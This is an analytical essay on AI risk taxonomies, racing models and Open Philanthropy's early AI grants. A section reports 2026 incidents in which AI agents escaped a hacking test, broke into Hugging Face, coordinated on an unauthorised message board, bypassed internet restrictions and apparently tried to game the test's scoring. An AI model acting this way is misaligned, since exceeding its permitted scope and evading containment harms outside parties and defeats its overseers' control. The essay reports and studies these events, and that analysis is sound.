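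They also warn that better safety research can backfire. Suppose a government refuses to use a new weapon because it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If engineers cut that chance to 10% and the government then uses the weapon, the risk has risen from zero to 10%. This problem arises mainly when rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies. If they would use a technology anyway, making it safer clearly helps. This complicates Open Philanthropy's early preference for technical work on accidents, although a funder that expected developers to deploy powerful AI anyway would still have good reason to support it.

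*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines one possible remedy, a pact in which the trailing state stays out of one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because each state loses something valuable if it cheats. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites.

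All these models assume a trade-off between safety and performance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI arms race* objected that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. Few customers would buy a delivery robot that regularly drives into rivers. The objection is strong for faults that appear quickly and annoy the buyer, but weaker for the accidents that worried Karnofsky most, which may not show up in tests.

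### How talk of a race can start one

In the models, enmity between competitors is fixed, but people's fear of losing depends partly on what others tell them. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) pointed out that governments and companies increasingly described AI development as a race. They thought both this language and an actual race could be dangerous, because either might encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to help find ways of talking about AI that encourage cooperation.

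In the 2013 model, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can be completely safe if enmity is 0.3. If politicians convince both sides that coming second would be as bad as a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and the risk rises from zero to 70%, even though neither side's technology has changed. Statements like Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world" could have this effect. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that his view had become commonplace in capitals around the world. It argued that people who saw AI development as an arms race misunderstood the risks and added new ones.

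Governments have raced before against rivals they overestimated. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to study nuclear weapons, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that when it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so the false belief can't explain the whole build-up.

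Changing the language would help most where people have exaggerated the competition. If two companies really are a few weeks apart and each expects the winner to take most of the market, renaming their rivalry won't make them less afraid of losing. The criticism also applies to people who want to prevent a race. Armstrong and his co-authors called their subject an AI arms race, and a warning that rivals will cut corners may persuade readers that being the only careful one is foolish.

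### Pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it intends to manage the risks of its AI systems. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition closely resembles the 2013 result, in which a leader can take every safety precaution only if its advantage is large enough. Bostrom had also warned that a developer in a close race would lose the option of pausing.

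Yet several developers did pause some training in the following months. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

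OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent got round a restriction on internet access on 20 September. OpenAI then announced a pause in other training and in tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

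The simplest model does not predict this. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, showed the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied on 7 September. If *D* was actually close to zero, the 2013 formula gives a safety level close to zero for any enmity above *D*. The comparison is rough, because companies may have much better models that they have not released, but OpenAI clearly accepted delays while a strong rival was close.

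Several reasons are plausible. The failures were visible and harmed OpenAI's own reputation, whereas a disaster in the model comes without warning and harms everyone equally. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, as the LessWrong reader would have expected. And a two-week pause may only slightly reduce a developer's chance of winning if luck still matters or a rival is pausing too. This fits Emery-Xu's version of the race better than the original.

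The pauses are also easier to see than the precautions companies skip. A company may announce that it has stopped training for two weeks, but it probably won't announce that it has shortened a safety test from six weeks to two. The events of 2026 therefore show that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping after an accident, but they are much weaker evidence about whether competition made the accidents more likely.

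On 12 September Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy in 2015 and now ran Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*).

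Anthropic's choice is what one would expect from the racing model. A company can admit evaluators without giving up much of its lead, but if it slows down alone, it may lose. The evaluators could also make later cooperation easier, because a promise to take precautions is more credible if outsiders can see whether the company keeps it. Rivals' public support for a slowdown is weaker evidence, because a company that hopes only its competitors will slow down has the same reason to express support as one that wants everyone to.

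President Trump rejected a slowdown, promising on 29 September not to hold the technology back, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On the same day, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord may help companies check on one another, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does not stop a company from breaking its word.

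Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Bostrom's argument about large groups applies here, since one well-funded developer that refuses to slow down can make the others afraid to slow down. But in the same remarks, reported in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Zuckerberg said Meta had held back one of its models over safety and security concerns. He was apparently willing to accept a delay when he could choose its length.

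## Whether misuse and accident can be kept apart

Under Karnofsky's 2016 scheme, harm from a faulty AI system counts as an accident even if a race led the company to launch it. This draws attention to the fault and away from the race. In 2019 two political scientists raised this problem as a general objection to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents.

### Harm without a villain or a malfunction

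Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the division into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach in the field. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They objected that both categories tend to cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. People who think this way will punish culprits, restrict obviously dangerous tools and write ethical guidelines for engineers, but they may miss chances to prevent the harm much earlier.

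Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look at structure as well, meaning the situation people are in and the incentives it gives them. Structural risk comes mainly from these incentives rather than from a malicious user or a malfunction. One way to recognise it is to ask whether the danger would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently. A company can train or replace a single careless engineer, but if anyone in the job would feel the same pressure, a replacement will probably make the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

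Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause it. Because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all, and waiting while a neighbour mobilised was dangerous. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged.

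AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If AI helps one country track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the country being tracked might attack first in a crisis because it fears losing its ability to retaliate, even if it only wants to defend itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen to reasonable people. Suppose a government would lose 60 by attacking first, 100 if it waited and its enemy attacked, and nothing if it waited and no attack came. Attacking first is the better choice only if the government thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60%. The enemy then acquires AI that can locate most of the government's missiles, so the government would now lose 200 if it waited and was attacked. The threshold falls to 30%. The government is no more aggressive than before, but it may now start a war in a crisis it would previously have waited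 out. If the enemy's missiles are just as exposed, the enemy faces the same choice, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to expect an attack, which could lead to a war in which neither side uses any AI.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a simple malfunction. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

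Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that preventing such crashes requires regulation and legal liability as well as better engineering. The Uber case is less clear than the railway case, because a single manager could have prevented this crash by insisting on keeping the brake on. It was therefore partly an ordinary failure of judgement.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author handled such mixed cases by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, and not mainly as a separate class. On this view, it is more useful to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures, than to ask what share of AI risk is structural. This seems right, and it makes the objection more modest. Misuse and accident can remain as classes, as long as nobody assumes that finding a culprit or a fault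 completes the explanation.

### Krueger's objection to the word "accident"

The AI researcher David Krueger went further and asked people to stop making the distinction without careful caveats. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that most existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, is structural, like climate change. He wrote that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people are selfish enough to accept a small risk of it for a large personal benefit. He therefore expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless governments regulated them.

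"Misuse" is the wrong word for this because it suggests that someone malicious intended the outcome. Krueger thought "accident" was also wrong because it suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, and so excuses developers who knew about the danger or should have known.

A commenter under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed degrees of blame from law that make the point more precise. Suppose an executive releases an AI system and it kills people:

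- With intent, she wanted the deaths.
- With oblique intent, she didn't want them but knew they would follow.
- If she was reckless, she knew there was a chance of deaths and went ahead.
- If she was negligent, she didn't know but should have.
- It was an accident only if nobody could have expected her to know.

Karnofsky's category of accidents would include at least the last three. This is reasonable for finding out why the software failed, but much less so for deciding whom to hold responsible.

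Several readers thought Krueger had misunderstood the word "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that a presidential commission investigated the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah gave the example of Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. He added that "structural" sounds more like an excuse to him, since it suggests that the system was at fault and no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

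Shah's objection is hard to dismiss, because a company that skipped a test can always say the market forced it to, and calling the risk structural makes that excuse easier to use. But Krueger's worry is also justified if every company in the market skips the same test.

The disagreement narrowed. Krueger clarified that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed that there were others, and described a war in which each side tells its AI to win and the two systems together kill everyone. Both systems obeyed their owners, and neither side necessarily misused them. But Byrnes still wanted a word for harm that an AI's designers never wanted, because newcomers often assume that the danger must be a bad person using AI, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. Krueger thought even that distinction was less clear than it seemed, since people's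 intentions are usually incomplete. For example, the designers in Byrnes's war wanted to win but did not want everyone to die.

### Why the two classes are still useful

Preventing misuse takes different skills from preventing accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that people worried about misuse look to experts in fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can be used to heal or kill, while people worried about accidents turn to machine learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, many of whom study how wars, segregation and other bad outcomes can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them.

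A funder has good reason to keep misuse and accident as separate classes even when one event has several causes, because each cause may need a different remedy. A hospital fire may start because of faulty wiring and spread because someone propped open a fire door to save time. The hospital needs an electrician and a new rule about doors, and it can act on both without deciding which was the real cause.

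As the example of a dictator with well-aligned AI showed, measures against one danger can also make the other worse. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think methods without this drawback are possible in principle. To reduce the danger from aligned AI, they recommend making systems robust, controlling them from outside and, especially, governing them well. A funder that grouped all this work under "AI safety" could easily overlook this conflict and assume that progress on alignment also reduces the risk of misuse.

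Neither argument requires misuse and accident to cover every risk. A funder could keep both classes and still miss the nuclear crisis described above, which is why later classifications usually include at least one more class.

### How later classifications changed the scheme

Karnofsky (2023) himself drew up a very different list in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, where he looked for ways that decisions made before transformative AI arrives could change the long-run future. He named misaligned AI, power imbalances, how people use early AI systems, new forms of intelligent life, lasting policies and norms, and the speed of development. He gave misuse no entry of its own, but covered part of it under power imbalances, where he discussed both a country that gets far ahead and do-it-yourself biology tools that could let almost anyone kill millions. He put manipulative persuasion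 under early uses.

He put misaligned AI first, partly because the other issues would hardly matter if AI systems defeated humanity. He also thought people overrated the idea of helping the "good guys" build powerful AI first. It is hard to tell who they are, and encouraging one government to race might cause others to start their own projects.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, kept malicious use but divided the rest into an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They took organisational risks seriously because even careful institutions have disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. This class covers the weak safety culture and suppressed warnings that Krueger thought the word "accident" hid. A risk in one class can also increase a risk in another. For example, a race may lead a company to spend less on security, and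 someone may then steal its AI system and use it for an attack.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks into four areas by which measures could prevent them: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Shah, who had disagreed with Krueger, wrote it with Dafoe and many others. The paper splits what Karnofsky called accidents into mistakes and misalignment, depending on whether the AI system "knows" that it is causing harm its developers did not intend. An AI makes a mistake if it overloads a power line because nobody told it the line needed repair, and is misaligned if it gives its supervisors answers it has the information to recognise as false.

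"Knowing" here requires only that the reason for the harm lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. Researchers can therefore in principle find misalignment by examining the AI, but to find a mistake they also have to look at where people are using it.

| Classification | Harm that people intend | Harm from AI systems that fail their developers | Harm from competition or wider change |
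|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2023 | No class of its own; partly power imbalances and early uses | Misaligned AI | Power imbalances, new life forms, lasting policies and norms, speed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use | Rogue AIs, organisational risks | AI race |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse | Misalignment, mistakes | Structural risks |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

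The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has three classes of risk that look much like Karnofsky's misuse, accidents and other risks. The resemblance does not show that Bengio's group took them from him, because asking whether somebody meant to do harm is an obvious way to begin sorting risks.

Later writers mostly credit sources other than Karnofsky's 2016 post. Hendrycks and colleagues credit their four kinds of cause to a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Shah and colleagues cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for structural risks, and compare their definition of misuse with the one in the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. Even Karnofsky's 2023 list does not refer to his 2016 post. Krueger recalled that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and others, had also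 used the distinction between misuse and accidents. All three were advising Karnofsky around that time, so the distinction is at least as likely to have spread through ideas shared among a few friends as directly from his post.

The DeepMind scheme has a gap that matters for the power grabs discussed earlier. It defines misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. If the head of an AI company uses the company's own systems to seize power, the developer intended the harm, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment. It is not structural either, because a different decision by one person would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and do not cover everything, and perhaps a company's safety plan should not be expected to protect against the company itself. But a government that adopted the scheme would leave out the same case.

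They also left structural risks out of their plan because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create. They left out mistakes as well, since ordinary safety engineering should handle most of them. The technical programme therefore covers only misuse and misalignment, two of the classification's four areas.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard case for any of these schemes. OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked the company, which had no part in the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

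METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack.

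Misuse explains very little of this incident. OpenAI had asked the models to hack within a test, but not to attack another company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, reached a similar view and noted that the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously.

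Measures against misuse might still have helped. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Companies use such guardrails largely because they can't trust every customer, but the guardrails can catch a dangerous action whether a criminal ordered it or an AI system chose it. Hugging Face had to stop the intruder and repair its systems, just as it would have after a deliberate attack.

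The attack fits the 2016 scheme well as an accident. OpenAI concluded that the agents' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. Fortune's July article said the agents were looking through Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. METR later concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. On either account, they were pursuing a goal related to the test in a way its designers did not want, much like the vacuum cleaner that empties its bag onto the carpet to score more points. Under the DeepMind definitions, this looks like misalignment rather than a mistake, because the attack resulted from how the agents pursued their task, not from their ignorance of some fact about the outside world.

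OpenAI's remedies mostly follow from this view. It planned to change how it trains its models and checks their alignment, monitor their written reasoning, and better secure its research systems. The security work matters because OpenAI blamed its security as much as its alignment, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Strong barriers can contain a model with harmful behavior that training hasn't removed.

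Krueger's criticism applies to what happened before July. The behaviour that led to the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and failed to act on others. In law, missing signs that should have been noticed suggests negligence, while noticing them and carrying on may suggest recklessness. No court had decided whether OpenAI was negligent or reckless, and the answer depends on who knew what at the time.

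The programmer Simon Willison nevertheless called the event an "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). He added that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and found that Hugging Face had already done so. "Accidental" is accurate in Byrnes's sense, since nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but it could give the impression that nobody had any warning. Acting on warnings requires people with the authority and the duty to stop a test when the first signs appear, which better training for the models would not provide. OpenAI did promise to centralise its response to incidents.

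The attack is harder to call structural. It would not count under the strict DeepMind definition if better safeguards at OpenAI alone would have prevented it, and they might well have. Detecting an unsafe action prevents it only if something or someone then intervenes, but a single company could arrange that too. Stopping any one of the 700 agents would probably have made little difference, but OpenAI controlled the training and supervision of all of them.

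Competition may still explain why OpenAI tested such capable models with reduced safeguards and carried on after the warnings. The test also harmed Hugging Face while benefiting OpenAI, and Krueger expected companies to neglect this kind of harm to outsiders. If competition was the cause, rules for one company will not be enough, because its competitors will face the same temptation. Governments could require every developer to contain dangerous tests and report escapes promptly, and could make developers pay for damage to others.

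It is plausible that competition made OpenAI less careful, but there is little evidence for it. Reports of missed warnings do not show why people missed them, and ordinary disorganisation could also have been the cause. The outside investigation was not designed to settle the question either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and any decision to keep going despite the earlier warnings would have come before that week.

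## The first strategy and governance grants, 2015 to 2020

Open Philanthropy spent most of its early AI money on technical research and on OpenAI. It made a few small grants for research on what governments and companies should do about AI until January 2019, when it recommended $55 million for a new think tank in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That was more than all its AI grants from 2016 and 2017 combined.

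Around 2016, people in the field usually called this kind of research AI strategy. AI governance, a broader term, later became the common name. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser used the term for the norms, laws, politics and institutions that will influence how AI affects society. He wanted Open Philanthropy to support people who put good ideas into practice as well as people who study them.

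### Where the money went

From 2015 to 2020, Open Philanthropy made 37 grants at least partly for their effect on AI governance, with only one in 2015 and 17 in 2020. The table shows 13 of the 37. Open Philanthropy did not label its grants by type of risk, so the last column is a judgement based on each grant's stated purpose.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Risk class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
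| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Part of a research competition on robust and beneficial AI | Mainly accidents, with a few policy projects |
| June 2016 | George Mason University, for the economist Robin Hanson | $277,435 | Scenarios in which many actors control advanced AI | Power shifts |
| November 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | Preliminary work on AI policy | No single class |
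| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | Strategic questions about AI risk | No single class |
| 2016 (dated March 2017) | Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | $1,995,425 | Financial reserves and new staff | Accidents, strategy and biosecurity |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | General support and a partnership | Mainly accidents, with some policy |
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Fellowships, research and meetings on AI governance | No single class |
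| 2017 | Yale University, for Allan Dafoe | $299,320 | Global politics of advanced AI | Power shifts and races |
| 2018 | Oxford University, for Dafoe | $429,770 | Continuation of the same research | Power shifts and races |
| 2018 | FHI | $12,250,810 committed, with more to follow if hiring went well | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy | Several |
| January 2019 | CSET at Georgetown University | $55,000,000 | Advice to policymakers on technology and security | Accidents, races and first strikes |
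| 2020 | Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation | $67,000 | Planning research on AI accidents during technology competition | Accidents and races |
| May 2020 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $450,000 | Visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher | No single class |

OpenAI and CSET received 82% of the roughly $104 million in the table, so a single decision could change the whole pattern of spending.

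Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* put the AI grants of 2016 at about $11 million. The largest was $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and $2.4 million went to a machine learning institute in Montreal. Together with $500,000 for MIRI, these technical research grants made up about 77% of the total. The year's two small policy and strategy grants, described in Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) and *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017), came to $231,000, or 2%. Including Hanson's grant raises the share to 4.6%.

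The FHI grant makes this share harder to estimate. If the whole grant counts as strategy, the figure for 2016 rises to 23%. But FHI also did technical research and worked on biosecurity, and it planned to put £1 million of the money into its reserves. Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of the FHI grant supported governance, and that between 35% and 90% of each of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and AI Impacts grants did. By those guesses, the governance work funded by these four grants made up at most about 11% of the year's total.

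In 2017 the total rose to about $40 million. Karnofsky reported that $30 million went to OpenAI and another $6.5 million to three technical safety grants. Together these made up 91% of the total. The Yale and UCLA gifts came to $1.84 million, or less than 5%.

Muehlhauser also put the governance share of the OpenAI grant between 35% and 90%. If he was right, the grant supported between $10.5 million and $27 million of governance work, and the share for 2017 was between 31% and 72%. His estimate seems generous, since Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that most of OpenAI's work was technical research to advance AI. The higher figures make sense only if the main result of the grant was Open Philanthropy's influence over how OpenAI behaved.

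Preventing deliberate misuse was not the main stated purpose of any of the 13 grants, though misuse was one of the two dangers Karnofsky had ranked highest in 2016. Open Philanthropy funded some of that work through its biosecurity budget. It recommended a little over $21 million for biosecurity in 2016, almost twice what it gave for AI, and one of its priorities there was the risk from cheaper and more widely available biotechnology. It had no comparable program for surveillance or cyberattacks.

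### Why strategy lagged behind

In 2017, Dewey said of AI strategy, "We're not really sure how to build this field." Open Philanthropy wanted people who understood machine learning, geopolitics and the history of technology policy, and who could judge AI developers' forecasts. As far as Dewey could tell, no academic discipline had such people. He called the strategy work so far "scattered and experimental". Open Philanthropy had made a few small grants to find out who would be productive.

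In 2016 and 2017, Open Philanthropy backed an economist, a digital rights group, two law professors and a political scientist. It chose the digital rights group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, because Peter Eckersley, who led the work there, had a background in technology policy and advocacy. The law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re of UCLA, planned to hire two fellows for three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*.

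Technical research was much easier to fund. Machine learning departments already contained people with most of the right skills, so Open Philanthropy could pay professors to take on interested students, and then fund workshops where they met. Dewey thought this was one of the best ways to prepare even if transformative AI arrived early, because doctoral students who already knew machine learning could start on safety problems immediately. The downside was also small, since the world would just have some extra researchers if alignment proved easier than expected.

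Dewey's reason for building fields applied equally to strategy. He thought a good outcome was much more likely if professionals had been criticising one another's work for years when transformative AI arrived than if hardly anyone had spent a career thinking about it. A funder can also count the people in a field as it grows, but cannot run several experiments on the long-term future to see which grant worked best.

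The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition funded 37 projects, six of them on policy or strategy. Open Philanthropy reviewed those six briefly in 2017 and thought it would probably not have wanted to fund any of them directly, though it had little confidence in this judgement. It was not fully satisfied with the technical projects either, and had become more worried that some researchers would describe their existing work as safety research without changing it.

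Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) that they knew of no other group with a record comparable to FHI's on strategic questions about AI. But they thought that much of FHI's most useful work came from Bostrom, whose own research was already funded, and that junior researchers got little guidance. FHI also had limited experience of policy analysis. More money might therefore have achieved much less than the first million did.

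Dewey's explanation is convincing but incomplete, because his colleagues had also looked for experts mainly in machine learning. Political scientists had studied arms races and failed bargains for decades. They lacked knowledge of AI, but that was a smaller problem than having no field at all, and Open Philanthropy could have paid some of them to learn. It began to do so with Dafoe in 2017. The staff were also cautious because they often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm.

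### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership and $10 million a year in general support for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the money alone to do some good, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Its staff wanted to get close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing AI research and employed some of the best researchers, and they thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Such an organisation could make safety research more respectable and offer careers to people who wanted to do it. Karnofsky intended to press for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems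 and good basic research.

The staff gave two main reasons for such a large sum. They thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it was fairly likely that OpenAI would have far more influence over events than any group working only on reducing risk. They also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead. A relationship with a leading developer could be useful in many futures, while a grant for one line of research might address the wrong problem.

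Open Philanthropy did not share OpenAI's early confidence in distributing AI widely. It thought wide distribution might be a good way to reduce risk, but that the opposite might also be true, for example if developers needed to keep a breakthrough secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to the second view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It hoped the two organizations' different starting assumptions would lead to useful arguments.

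Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. The ties also affected the evidence, because the staff based their view that OpenAI was one of the two leading organisations largely on the opinions of their technical advisers, who included both men. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups, and its judgement held up, since OpenAI became one of the most important developers. It is harder to know whether a funder without these ties would have paid as much for the partnership.

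Critics of the OpenAI grant can cite Open Philanthropy's own account of racing. Ten months after Karnofsky's warning, it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, one of the competitors. That same month, when it explained a grant to FHI one fifteenth the size, it published a list of four concerns. It published no such list for OpenAI and did not discuss whether the money might intensify competition.

The 2013 racing model shows how that could happen. Suppose DeepMind leads OpenAI by 0.3 and enmity between them is 0.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the grant narrows the lead to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. A partnership that made the competitors less hostile could cancel this effect, but only if it lowered enmity to about 0.33. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off, in which Open Philanthropy's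 influence had to do enough good to make up for any extra speed.

Dewey was encouraged that the two developers' safety teams had published joint research on training AI with human feedback, which was some evidence of goodwill between them. Open Philanthropy had played no direct part in the research.

Another reply is that the grant did not speed OpenAI up very much. Open Philanthropy stressed that OpenAI had other significant sources of money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant recalled that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would not have minded a refusal, and that he had not offered the seat to escape a worse deal elsewhere.

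If OpenAI hardly needed the money, the grant probably contributed less to a race, but it also looks more expensive, because Altman might have welcomed Karnofsky onto the board for a much smaller sum. Open Philanthropy's defenders would find it hard to argue both that OpenAI hardly needed the money and that the money bought a lot of influence.

What Karnofsky achieved on the board is still unclear. Another participant in the forum discussion doubted how much anyone could legally disclose, and noted that it is generally hard to show what would have happened without a given director. A later episode suggests that a board seat gives limited control. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was on the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back in charge within days. Karnofsky had left by then, so the episode doesn't test his influence. But OpenAI had grown much larger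 and richer since 2017, and a funder that hopes to restrain a developer when its AI becomes powerful has to expect the same problem.

### Dafoe's research group and GovAI

GovAI began as a small group inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, a research project manager at FHI, set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group in 2016. The group aimed to help researchers and political actors choose the best strategy as AI developed, and had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers.

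In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, where Dafoe was an assistant professor. They paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as Dafoe's salary and moving costs while he worked in Oxford. The next gift, in 2018, went to the University of Oxford.

FHI then received the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Good Ventures explained that part of it was for hiring and keeping staff in FHI's Governance of AI Program, which became GovAI. Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of the donation supported governance, which would be at most $4.3 million of the sum committed.

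By the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy was treating GovAI almost as a routine recipient. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* refers to earlier explanations for the pros and cons, and says a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

Dafoe and Flynn had started the group before the Yale gifts, and Open Philanthropy helped it grow. The Future of Life Institute also gave Dafoe $276,000 through its *Governance of AI Programme* grant, nearly as much as the two Yale gifts. Still, turning a group with thirty volunteers into a research centre would have been difficult without someone willing to pay salaries for several years.

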